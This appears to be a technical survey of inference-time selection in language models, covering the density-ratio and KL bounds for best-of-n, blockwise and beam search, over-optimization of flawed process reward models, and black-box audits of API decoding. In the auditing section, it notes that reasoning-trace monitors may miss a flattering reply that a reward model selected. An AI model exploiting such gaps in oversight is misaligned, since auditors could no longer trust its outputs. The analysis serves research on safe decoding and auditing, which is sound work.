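In blockwise best-of-n, the decoder draws $n$ continuations of a fixed length, keeps the highest-scoring one, and repeats from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that this method's KL divergence from the model is at most the formula for one selection times the expected number of blocks. The table compares it with ordinary best-of-n when both methods generate as much text as 16 complete outputs. The last two rows apply the ratio bound and the KL bound to an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the model.

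| | Best of 16 complete outputs | Best of 16 for each of ten blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum density ratio | 16 | $16^{10}$, about $10^{12}$ |
| KL divergence, at most | 1.84 nats | 18.4 nats |
| Ceiling on the event from the density ratio | 0.0016% | none |
| Ceiling on the event from the KL divergence | 18% | none |

With ten blocks, neither bound rules out that the event happens every time. The ratio bound allows a probability of up to 6.6% after four blocks and stops being informative at the fifth. The KL bound is much weaker for the first few blocks but stays informative until the eighth.

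A bound may allow an event that would never happen, so it helps to calculate how likely the event can become. This depends on how its rarity is spread over the steps. Suppose the event requires one particular continuation at each of several steps, and the judge selects that continuation whenever it appears among the 16 candidates.

| Steps that must go a particular way | Probability of each under the model | Probability of the event under blockwise best-of-16 |
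|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in a million | one in 62,500 |
| 2 | one in 1,000 | one in 4,000 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 11% |
| 10 | 25% | 91% |

All four events have a probability of one in a million under the model. If a single step accounts for the rarity, blockwise selection makes the event no more likely than best-of-16 on whole outputs does. If the rarity comes from a series of ten fairly ordinary choices, blockwise selection makes the event the usual result. A fraudulent letter might be rare in this second way, with no single sentence that is unusual. Blockwise selection has this effect only if the judge favours the event at each step, which may happen if the judge scores it wrongly.

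*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, by Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), provides two measures of how far a search's target distribution is from the imitated one. The action-level coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of target density to imitated density at any single step, and the sequence-level coverage coefficient is the largest such ratio for a complete output. A ratio of 2 per step can become $2^H$ over $H$ steps, which exceeds a million at $H=20$.

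Rohatgi and colleagues use these coefficients to measure computing time. A method that samples complete outputs and rejects the unsuitable ones takes time proportional to the sequence-level coefficient. A method that rejects single steps, given exact values for partial outputs, takes time roughly proportional to the action-level coefficient times the number of steps. Stepwise selection can therefore be exponentially faster at reaching outputs that the model rarely writes. But when tree search gains this speed, it loses the density-ratio cap. A large sequence-level coefficient means that some output has become far more common than it was under the model, whether or not anyone intended that.

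As with quantilizers, the caps multiply when a product uses best-of-n repeatedly. If it applies best-of-16 to each of ten replies in a conversation, the cap for the whole conversation is $16^{10}$.

### Figures from one blockwise decoder

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) reports KL figures for RMOD, a decoder of this type. RMOD draws several candidates for each block, uses value models to predict how helpful and how harmless the finished reply will be, and gives more weight to whichever goal is doing worse. Son and colleagues ran it on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and compared it with versions of the model that they had tuned and then sampled once. The reward in the last column is the lower of the average helpfulness and average harmlessness rewards.

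| Method | Tokens per block | Candidates per block | KL divergence (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 16 | 2 | at most 2.9 | 0.68 |
| RMOD | 16 | 4 | at most 9.4 | 0.95 |
| RMOD | 16 | 16 | at most 27.7 | 1.27 |
| RMOD | 256 | 16 | at most 3.0 | 0.80 |
| Model trained to imitate RMOD's replies | – | 1 | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| Model tuned by reinforcement learning (GRPO) | – | 1 | 336 | 0.78 |
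| Model tuned on pairs of replies (DPO) | – | 1 | 0.6 | 0.39 |

Choosing among four candidates for each 16-token block earned more reward than choosing among 16 candidates for each 256-token block. Here, selecting more often was more effective than selecting from more candidates, as the limits $b^k$ and $n$ would suggest. The figure of 27.7 nats implies about 15 blocks per reply, which gives a maximum density ratio of around $10^{18}$.

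Son and colleagues calculated the RMOD figures from the blockwise formula rather than measuring them, because they knew of no straightforward way to evaluate a blockwise decoder's divergence. At least one figure is a looser bound than it needs to be. The table lists 3.0 nats for 256-token blocks, but they limited replies to 256 tokens, so one block should cover the whole reply and the bound should be 1.84 nats.

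The figures for the three tuned models are estimates from 16 samples per prompt. The model tuned to imitate RMOD stayed much closer to the original than RMOD's bound requires, but its reward was also lower, so it doesn't show how far RMOD itself moved. The reinforcement-learning model moved 336 nats without any search, far beyond the limit for any search in the table, so decoding can change a model's output distribution less than tuning does.

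### Decoders that list tokens

The limits $n$ and $b^k$ come from sampling, since a decoder can't select an output it never draws. Greedy decoding and beam search rank every possible next token instead of sampling, so they can always consider an improbable one. A decoder that returns the same output $x$ every time has a density ratio of $1/p(x)$, the largest possible for $x$, because no probability can exceed 1. Keeping only a few candidates at each step does little to limit this ratio, since it restricts a token's rank rather than its probability. If the model divides its probability among thousands of tokens, even the highest-ranked one may be improbable. Monte Carlo tree search has the same limit when it lists tokens instead of sampling them, since its selection formula adds no further limit.

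Some versions of beam search do sample. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a decoder that has no access to the model's probabilities. It draws $N$ next tokens for each partial output, estimates their probabilities from how often they appear, and keeps the partial outputs with the highest estimates. The limit for this decoder is $N^L$ for an output of $L$ tokens.

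A decoder that estimates token probabilities from samples is unreliable for rare tokens. If a token with a probability of one in 100,000 appears once in 100 samples, the decoder estimates its probability at 1%, a thousand times too high. Such errors can push the best answer out of the beam. One proof of this uses a model in which each correct token has a probability of $1/C$, with $C$ at least 50. The decoder discards the correct answer at least half of the time unless it draws more than $C^2/16$ samples per step, which is about 156 for $C=50$.

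One proposal is to discard every token whose estimated probability is below a threshold. This reduces the number of samples needed from roughly $C^2$ to nearly $C$, if the correct answer is also the most probable path at every length. The threshold protects against rare tokens as a vote does. With 100 samples and a threshold of 5%, a token with a probability of one in 1,000 has to appear five times to be kept, which happens about once in 14 million attempts. Without the threshold, it has a 10% chance of entering the comparison. But a threshold doesn't protect against a sequence of ten tokens with a probability of 25% each, because every token passes.

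### What a KL divergence leaves out

For a decoder that always returns one output, the KL divergence for that prompt is $-\log p(x)$, which is often tens of nats. The 200-token answer with a geometric mean token probability of 0.9 gives 21 nats, and lowering the mean to 0.8 gives 45. In Eikema and Aziz's English–German tests, the rarer beam search outputs typically had a density ratio of at least 300, which corresponds to at least 5.7 nats.

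These numbers are larger than the 1.84 nats of best-of-16, but that doesn't mean beam search is more dangerous. KL divergence measures how much a decoder has concentrated or moved probability, regardless of what the outputs contain. A decoder that always gives the same bland reply to a question can have a divergence of 45 nats, most of it from choosing one wording among a great many.

The measure can even rank a worse decoder as closer to the imitated distribution. Among decoders that always return the same output, the one that returns the mode has the smallest divergence, because the mode has the highest probability. For the example sentence from machine translation, always returning the empty string has a divergence of 6.9 nats, compared with 7.1 for always returning the correct translation. In the made-up model with 10,000 harmless replies and one stock threat, a decoder that always returns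 the threat has a divergence of 4.6 nats, compared with 9.2 for one that always returns a particular harmless reply.

Grouping the outputs by content corrects this. If the only categories are "threat" and "harmless", the decoder that always threatens still has a divergence of 4.6 nats, while the one that never does has 0.01. But someone has to choose the categories, and imitation was attractive partly because it protects against harms nobody thought to list.

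KL divergence and the maximum density ratio can also differ on which method stays closer to the model. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a method they call rewind-and-repeat, which draws complete outputs one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a share $w$ of the model's outputs reach it, the density ratio is $1/w$ for each of those outputs and 0 for the rest, and the KL divergence is $\log(1/w)$. A quantilizer with $q=w$ has the same distribution. Rewind-and-repeat draws $1/w$ outputs on average.

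A fair comparison uses a threshold that makes the methods equally good at raising the score. The output of best-of-16 beats a fresh sample from the model at most $16/17$ of the time, or 94%. Rewind-and-repeat reaches the same rate with $w=2/17$.

| | Best-of-16 | Rewind-and-repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against a fresh sample | 94% | 94% |
| Outputs drawn | 16 | 8.5 on average |
| KL divergence | 1.84 nats | 2.14 nats |
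| Maximum density ratio | 16 | 8.5 |

Beirami and colleagues judge the trade-off by KL divergence and conclude that best-of-n is better, although they note that rewind-and-repeat achieves more with the same amount of compute. Rewind-and-repeat gives a stronger guarantee that rare events stay rare, because its density ratio is about half as large, but it needs a threshold that suits the prompt. If only one output in a million passes, the method will keep drawing until it finds one, and the density ratio will be a million. Best-of-n avoids this because it draws a fixed number of outputs, $n$.

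A measure that gives more weight to large ratios is more useful for safety. One such measure, $A$, is the average of the density ratio itself, rather than its logarithm, over the decoder's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an event with probability ε under the model has a probability of at most $\sqrt{A\varepsilon}$ under the decoder. Mroueh's bound on the chi-squared divergence, which equals $A-1$, implies that $A$ is at most $n^2/(2n-1)$ for best-of-n, or 8.3 for $n=16$. An event with a one-in-a-million probability under the model then has a probability of at most 0.29% under the decoder. This limit is far below the 18% from the KL divergence but still far above the 0.0016% from the maximum ratio.

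Direct measurements of divergence are scarcer than bounds. For a deterministic decoder, the divergence on a given prompt is the negative log-probability of its output, which is easy to compute if the model's probabilities are available. For best-of-n, the exact divergence depends on the scores of all the outputs the model might have produced. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses only the model's probability for the returned output. The estimate was close to the true divergence in their examples, and they conjecture, without a proof, that its average is never below the true value. For rewind-and-repeat, the divergence can be estimated from the number of draws alone. If the decoder accepts the $M$th output, the sum $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{M-1}$ is correct on average. Tree search is harder to measure because the probability of its output depends on every set of candidates and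 scores that could have led to it.

### The strategies compared

In the table below, $n$ is the number of complete outputs or of candidates per block, $b$ the number of sampled children per node, and $k$ the number of steps or blocks. The limits are relative to independent sampling from the same model with the same prompts. A limit on the density ratio is the worst case over all scores and models, and most outputs will have a ratio far below it.

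| Strategy | Selection rule | Maximum density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Effect on rare outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | None | 1 | 0 | None |
| Majority voting | Agreement on the answer | $n$ | At most $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$ | Makes rare answers rarer if equivalent answers are counted together |
| Minimum Bayes risk decoding | Average similarity to the other samples | $n$ | At most $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$ | Usually makes them rarer, unless the metric overrates them |
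| Best-of-n | Score of the complete output | $n$ | At most $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$ | Up to $n$ times likelier if they score highly, otherwise rarer |
| Rewind-and-repeat | First score to reach a threshold that a share $w$ of outputs pass | $1/w$ | $\log(1/w)$ | $1/w$ times likelier if they pass, otherwise impossible |
| Blockwise best-of-n | Score of each block | $n^k$ | At most $k\left(\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}\right)$ | Can make them common if each step is fairly ordinary and scores highly |
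| Tree of thoughts or Monte Carlo tree search, with sampled steps | Score of partial and complete outputs | $b^k$ | At most $k\log b$ | As for blockwise best-of-n, with more chances to recover from a poor step |
| Monte Carlo tree search over listed tokens | Score, with the model's probabilities guiding exploration | $1/p(x)$ | At most the average of $-\log p(x)$ | Often leaves them untried in a short search, but has no fixed cap |
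| Greedy decoding and beam search | Likelihood | $1/p(x)$ | $-\log p(x)$ | Removes most of them, but can make one with a fixed wording certain |

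## What happens when the score that guides the search is wrong?

A search guided by a faulty score selects for the score's errors as well as for quality. The top-scoring candidate among many often has a score that is too high, and a step-by-step search selects candidates this way repeatedly. Past some point, more searching can raise the score while the outputs stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization.

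### How selection finds the errors

Suppose sixteen partial solutions are equally good, and a scorer rates each at its true value plus a normally distributed random error with mean zero. The largest of the sixteen errors is on average 1.77 standard deviations above zero, so the decoder picks a candidate that looks much better than the rest but is not. Picking the highest score causes this overestimate, even though the scorer does not overrate candidates on average.

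Taejong Joo and Diego Klabjan build a theory of guided search on this extreme-value effect in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. In their model, the score of a partial solution $\tau$ after $t$ steps is

$$\hat V(\tau)=V(\tau)+\beta_t(\tau)+\varepsilon_t(\tau)$$

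Here $V$ is the true value, $\beta_t$ is a systematic bias of limited size, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise that is independent for each candidate, with standard deviation $\sigma_t$.

Their main theorem concerns a greedy search, which keeps only the candidate with the highest score. It gives a minimum probability that this candidate is a dead end even though a viable one was available. Draw a line at some score. The search is certain to fail if every viable candidate scores below the line and at least one dead end scores above it. These two events are independent, so their probabilities multiply. With $N^\star$ viable candidates and $N^-$ dead ends, the result is

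$$P(\text{failure})\ge\max_a\;\Phi(a)^{N^\star}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(a+\frac{\Gamma}{\sigma}\right)^{N^-}\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $a$ sets the height of the line, and $\Gamma$ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any dead end before noise. A weak language model raises this minimum in two ways, because it produces fewer viable candidates and more dead ends.

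If the only viable candidate has a true value two standard deviations above that of every dead end, an unbiased scorer ranks it above a given dead end 92% of the time.

| Dead ends beside the viable candidate | Theorem's minimum | Actual probability of failure | Chance of surviving ten such steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 8% | 44% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 18% | 14% |
| 15 | 20% | 41% | 0.6% |
| 63 | 39% | 62% | below 0.01% |

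The last column falls so quickly because a greedy search can't recover once it has chosen a dead end. Joo and Klabjan prove a general version of this, in which the probabilities of avoiding a dead end at each step are multiplied together. They assume that the noise in the scores stays level or shrinks as a solution gets longer, because the final answer is closer. The risk in their model builds up over many steps, even though later scores are no noisier than earlier ones. The theory best fits models that can't correct themselves. If a model can detect a mistake and start again, almost every opening is viable by this definition.

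The table keeps the number of viable candidates at one, but a larger sample normally contains more. With four viable candidates among 64, the probability of failure is 20%, half the probability with one among 16. Independent normal noise makes a search unreliable but doesn't explain why drawing more candidates at a step would make the outputs worse.

A systematic scoring error can have more effect as the number of candidates grows. Suppose that one output in a hundred contains a confident but worthless "check" of its own answer, and that the scorer rates any such output above all others. The search then selects such an output 4% of the time from 4 candidates, 47% from 64 and 99% from 512. Learned scorers are likely to make their worst errors on unusual outputs, because their training data contains few examples of them. Selection can then favour outputs that are rare in the imitated distribution,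 which is a problem for the argument from imitation.

### What a wider beam changes

A beam that keeps $w$ partial solutions loses its last viable one only if at least $w$ dead ends outscore it at the same step. With one viable candidate and fifteen dead ends, keeping four candidates instead of one reduces the probability of failure from 41% to 11%. Joo and Klabjan extend their theorem from greedy search to beams by requiring $w$ dead ends above the threshold instead of one.

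This protection depends on the errors being independent. If the fifteen dead ends are three ideas in five wordings each, and the scorer makes the same error on every wording of an idea, the probability of failure is 18% whether the beam holds one candidate or five. Continuations a model samples from the same node are often near-duplicates, so a beam may be much less diverse than its width suggests.

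Widening the beam also doesn't prevent errors in the final choice. If the decoder uses the same score to select the one output the user receives, it can still pick an overrated answer over a correct one that stayed in the beam until the end.

### Guided search against plain sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) found that guided search does better than repeated sampling at small budgets but worse at large ones. Either a value model or a process reward model guided a beam search over reasoning steps. The experiments used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems at five levels of difficulty.

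They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. On GSM8K, search with the process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search with the value model lost its lead at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

The table gives the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH. Level 5 is the hardest.

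| Scorer | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

With 32 solutions, search did worst on the harder problems, where it is supposed to help. The deficit was larger on unfamiliar problems. When Yu, Li and Wang left Level 5 problems out of the training data, the value model's deficit on that level grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

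To find the cause, they had the language model complete each partial solution several times and checked whether any completion was correct. In 77% to 89% of the failures with the value model, the search had generated and then discarded a partial solution that could still lead to the correct answer. Generating more candidates per step did not help and sometimes lowered coverage.

The comparison gave both methods the same number of finished solutions, although the search generated about eight continuations for each one it kept. At equal compute, repeated sampling would have looked even better. But coverage counts a problem as solved if any sampled solution is correct, even if nobody could pick that solution out from the others. This is the right measure when an exact checker makes the final choice, as in theorem proving. A decoder that chooses with a learned score will get fewer problems right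 than its coverage suggests.

Best-of-n with a learned score does have to make that choice, but it still did at least as well as the tree search in Cinquin and colleagues' *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. According to Joo and Klabjan, the tree search in that study fell further behind as it went deeper and on unfamiliar problems.

Joo and Klabjan's own experiments are less discouraging for search. They tested two small models on four sets of mathematics problems, with budgets of 16 and 64 candidates. Ordinary beam search guided by a process reward model beat best-of-n in 5 of the 16 combinations of model, problem set and budget, tied in 2 and lost in 9. It won once and lost six times at a budget of 16, but won four times and lost three at 64. Search therefore did better against best-of-n with the larger budget, the opposite of the trend that Yu, Li and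 Wang found. The different baselines may explain this, because best-of-n relies on the same imperfect scorer and becomes more exposed to its errors as the budget grows, whereas the coverage that Yu, Li and Wang used for comparison doesn't depend on a scorer. Many of the gaps between beam search and best-of-n were also small, and two of the four sets had only 30 problems each.

### Errors that add up without maximizing

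A decoder can avoid taking the maximum by sampling each step in proportion to the model's probability times the estimated value. If the estimates are correct, this gives exactly the distribution the designer wants. Rohatgi and colleagues show that small errors in the estimates can still add up over a long output.

In one example, a model writes strings of *a*, *b* and *c*, all equally likely at every position. The goal is to sample uniformly from the strings that contain no *c*. The value of an unfinished string without a *c* is the chance that the remaining tokens also avoid *c*. Suppose the estimates of this value are correct for strings ending in *b* and 10% too high for strings ending in *a*. The decoder never writes *c*, but at each position it writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

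For a single token, only 2.4% of the probability is misplaced, but this rises to about 19% for 100 tokens and 55% for 1,000. The probability of an individual output can be off by much more. A string of only a's becomes about 105 times as likely as intended at 100 tokens, and about $10^{20}$ times as likely at 1,000.

The errors build up because the estimates at successive steps are inconsistent with one another. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error would not grow with length if the estimates were the exact values for some slightly different goal.

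In another example, the estimates are correct but one token late. The model writes 0 and 1 equally often, but the intended distribution contains 73% ones. The late estimate is always within a factor of two of the true value, but it is the same for both possible next tokens, so it doesn't affect the choice and the decoder still writes 50% ones. The estimate contains information about the previous token, but a decoder could use it only by going back and changing that token.

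### An exact value that misleads beam search

Value models usually estimate the average result from each opening, but finding the best output requires an estimate of the best result each opening can reach. Beam search can therefore miss the best output even when the averages are exact.

Rohatgi and colleagues construct a problem in which the model writes $H$ bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. An output that starts with 1 always earns a small reward of $2^{1-H/2}$. An output that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its second half is all zeros, and nothing otherwise. The second half is all zeros with probability $2^{-H/2}$, so outputs that start with 0 earn half as much on average as those that start with 1.

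Until the halfway point, every opening that starts with 1 therefore outranks every opening that starts with 0. The beam keeps an opening that starts with 0 only if it is wider than $2^{H/2-1}$, which is 524,288 partial outputs for 40 bits. Any narrower beam returns an output with a reward of about 0.000002, although a reward of 1 is possible. Sampling outputs in proportion to their reward would give an average reward of at least one third.

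If each opening were scored by the best reward it can reach, a beam of any width would succeed. But calculating that best reward could be as hard as solving the problem, whereas developers can estimate the average reward by sampling a few completions. The loss is smaller in a related example with a different value function, where beam search earns a reward of one half and sampling averages almost two thirds. Rohatgi and colleagues also note that beam search does better than sampling on some problems.

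### Relying less on the score

Joo and Klabjan propose a remedy called maximin search, which prevents a beam from filling up with similar candidates. At each step it keeps the set $S$ of partial solutions with the highest value of

$$\sum_{i\in S}\hat V(\tau_i)-B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j\in S}K_{ij}}$$

Here $K_{ij}$ measures how similar partial solutions $i$ and $j$ are, from 0 to 1, and $B$ is an allowance for error in the scores. If the scorer makes similar errors on similar partial solutions, the subtracted term is the largest total error the set could contain, so the search maximizes the set's worst-case value.

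Suppose a beam holds two candidates and $B=0.5$. Two near-copies that score 0.9 each have a combined value of $1.8-1.0=0.8$. Pairing one of them with an unrelated idea that scores 0.7 gives $1.6-0.71=0.89$, so the search keeps that pair instead.

Joo and Klabjan report that maximin search improved on ordinary guided beam search by 17% to 35% on average and was the best method in 14 of 16 settings, including four ties. It added less than 1% to the running time. But the average gains calculated from the accuracies in their results table are 3% to 28%, and they depend heavily on the two 30-problem sets, where one more correct answer can be a large relative gain. On the two larger sets, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.4.

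Maximin search protects against a scorer that overrates one group of similar candidates. It helps little if the scorer overrates many unrelated candidates, and it uses the same scorer's features to determine which candidates are similar. It also doesn't limit how much more likely an output can become.

Adding randomness is a simpler way to depend less on the ranking. Yu, Li and Wang replaced strict selection by score with a random draw that favoured higher scores. On the MATH problems, including those at difficulty levels left out of training, this made the search 3 to 12 percentage points more likely to keep a usable partial solution at each selection. A very weak preference for high scores worked better on these problems than a strong one. If the scores run from 0 to 1, as their training targets do, the weakest setting made the top candidate only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as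 the bottom one. Almost ignoring the value model was therefore better for keeping one usable path among eight than following its ranking, but Yu, Li and Wang did not report whether this led to more correct final answers.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) modifies best-of-n by lowering the reward model's score for unusual outputs. The method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary outputs from the language model. This network predicts badly on unfamiliar kinds of output, and the method subtracts a penalty proportional to its error. This is a form of pessimism, which means assuming the worst where the score is uncertain.

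The test used outputs from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and the penalty was trained only on GSM8K questions. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples. BIG-Bench Hard is a varied set of reasoning tasks.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
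| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The first row is a clear case of over-optimization, since the reward of the selected output can only rise as the decoder draws more samples. The penalty reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell somewhat in every case. On two of the three sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model, so much of the benefit came from choosing typical outputs. This fits the argument from imitation, which also favours typical outputs. But the penalty also lowers the score of unusual correct answers and misses wrong answers written in an ordinary style. The method applies to complete outputs, so it doesn't stop a step-by-step search from discarding a good opening. Yu, Wu and Block prove that the method improves on best-of-n, but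 only for a simplified setting where the reward is linear.

An exact checker removes errors from the final choice. If a proof verifier can identify any correct proof among the samples, accuracy equals coverage. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that rule-based checkers usually need a known answer or a precise specification, and that many judge only the end result. A search that compares partial solutions may therefore still need a learned scorer, which can discard the correct path before the checker can test it. The paper also reports that learned scorers often become less accurate on unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels and reasoning styles.

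Researchers can detect over-optimization only if they have a trustworthy measure of quality to compare with the score. Partly for this reason, nearly all of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. Researchers know much less about how quickly search over-optimizes a score for helpfulness or harmlessness in ordinary conversation, because there is seldom an exact checker.

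## Can a user or an auditor tell that an output was selected?

A single reply almost never shows that a decoder chose it over others. Someone who knows what the model produces without selection can query a service repeatedly and detect that its replies differ from independent samples, but can seldom tell why. Users and auditors therefore have to rely on disclosure by the provider. OpenAI and Google both sell modes that run several attempts in parallel before returning one answer, but their descriptions mostly leave out how many attempts they run and how they produce the final answer from them.

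### What one reply can show

A reply chosen by best-of-16 sampling is one of 16 ordinary samples from the model. A single draw could have produced the same text, so a reader may not be able to tell from the wording that it was selected.

A single reply can still be evidence of selection, because selection makes some replies more likely and others less likely. By Bayes' rule, seeing output $x$ multiplies the odds that the decoder selects by the density ratio $d(x)/p(x)$, which is the probability of $x$ with selection divided by its probability without it. For a choice among $n$ samples this ratio is at most $n$, so one reply from best-of-16 can raise the odds at most 16-fold, and only for an observer who can calculate both probabilities. In the toy model, a majority vote over 25 samples gives A 85% of the time instead of 60%, so an answer of A raises the odds of a vote by a factor of only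 1.4, and an answer of B lowers them by a factor of 2.6.

Visible reasoning doesn't help much in detecting selection, because it comes from the winning candidate and the model wrote it before the decoder compared the candidates. If A wins a vote by 14 to 11, the user reads an argument for A that looks just like one from a unanimous vote. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports how well a monitor can infer properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning trace. Such a monitor may notice a candidate that plans to mislead the user. But if a reward model scored one flattering reply above fifteen blunt ones, the winner's trace won't show that.

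### What repeated queries can show

Suppose an auditor knows that the toy model gives A 60% of the time and suspects that a service takes a vote of 25. The auditor queries the service 30 times and concludes that it is voting if A comes back at least 23 times. This would happen in about 4% of such 30-query tests without a vote and about 92% with one, so roughly 30 queries are enough. An auditor who first has to estimate the 60% by sampling the bare model needs about 60 replies from both the model and the service, or about 120 in total.

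This test requires access to the bare model, because otherwise 85% could be the model's own rate. Even with access, the result doesn't show that a vote was used. Sampling the toy model at a temperature of about 0.24 also gives A 85% of the time, with the six wordings of A equally common. A vote that shows the user a random one of the outputs that gave the winning answer has exactly the same distribution, so no number of queries can distinguish the two decoders. Longer replies would normally distinguish them, because a low temperature also makes the wording less varied, while a vote on final answers has little effect on wording.

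Decoders that always return the same output are easier to spot. Independent sampling gives B four times in a row only 2.6% of the time. Two identical copies of a long reply are strong evidence against ordinary sampling, but they don't show whether the reply came from beam search, greedy decoding or a stored copy.

Querying works worst for auditing rare behaviour, which is the kind the argument from imitation is about. If best-of-16 raises the probability of an event from one in a million to one in 62,500, an auditor needs about 300,000 queries to tell the two rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way, and has to recognize the event when it occurs.

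### Tests of decoding settings and model identity

Researchers can recover some decoder settings from outputs alone. In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023), Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues looked for truncation, where a decoder samples only from the most likely next tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

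An auditor can estimate a system's sampling settings by repeatedly asking it for one word and counting the different words it returns. The prompts should have many about equally good answers, such as a request for a random noun. If two such prompts both stop yielding new words at 40, the system probably uses top-k sampling with $k = 40$. If the counts differ between prompts, top-p sampling is more likely, and the share of the expected distribution that the returned words cover estimates $p$.

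On four open models with $k$ between 1 and 500, the estimates of $k$ were off by 0.9 to 2.3 on average. When repeatedly asked to roll a twenty-sided die, ChatGPT gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. Estimates of its $p$ from four prompts, with 115 to 500 queries each, ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, but they could not be checked against OpenAI's actual settings.

Majority voting could easily fool this method. If the model's die rolls are slightly uneven, voting makes the less likely numbers even rarer, and an auditor who counts missing numbers would wrongly report truncation. Ippolito and colleagues tried to detect only top-k and top-p, and they left out beam search because its effects appear only over more than one word. They also warn that a service can look like greedy decoding if it reuses stored replies, and like top-k if it routes queries at random among several greedy models. They say a concurrent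 project, *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023), covers combined strategies, including beam search.

A broader test asks whether an API (an interface through which programs query a model) serves the same distribution as a reference copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect samples from both and compute

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

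where $x$ and $x'$ are reference outputs, $y$ and $y'$ are API outputs, and $k$ measures how similar two outputs are. The result, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is zero if the two distributions are the same. In the toy model, let $k$ be 1 for the same answer and 0 otherwise. Comparing independent sampling with a vote of 25 then gives $0.52+0.74-2\times0.57=0.12$. To see whether a value is too large to be chance, the auditor can shuffle the samples between the two piles many times and recompute it.

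In their simulations, the best measure of similarity was the number of positions at which two outputs have the same token. With 25 prompts and about ten samples per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% for distortions such as watermarking and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). In summer 2024, they audited 31 commercial APIs for four Llama models, at less than a dollar each, and found that 11 served a different distribution from the weights Meta had published.

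Selection changes the distribution too, so this test could flag it if the auditor has the weights and applies the settings the API claims to use. The auditor still wouldn't know whether selection was the cause. The test would also miss some selection, because counting matches by position only compares how often each token appears in each place. Suppose a model writes *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* equally often, and a decoder draws many candidates and picks one whose letters agree. It almost always returns *aa* or *bb*, but each letter still fills each position half the time, so the discrepancy is zero however many samples the auditor collects.

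Most newer tests try to detect providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs a faithful copy of the claimed model, including its decoding parameters, so it works only for models with public weights. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the developer's official API. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints. But if the official API selects its outputs, the reference outputs are selected too, so the comparison can't reveal the selection. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test from Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from OpenAI's. It also cautions that passing the test doesn't certify faithful service, because the test covers only the samples examined.

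*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, goes furthest in looking past the decoder. Honest providers change temperatures, truncate, penalize repetition and add system prompts, usually without documenting any of it, so the method treats all of this as legitimate. The auditor runs each reply through a local copy of the claimed model and computes

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}$$

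Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal the model would produce at that position. The auditor picks the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to about zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3, as replies from another model tend to do. With 200 requests, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a provider sent 10% of requests to a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

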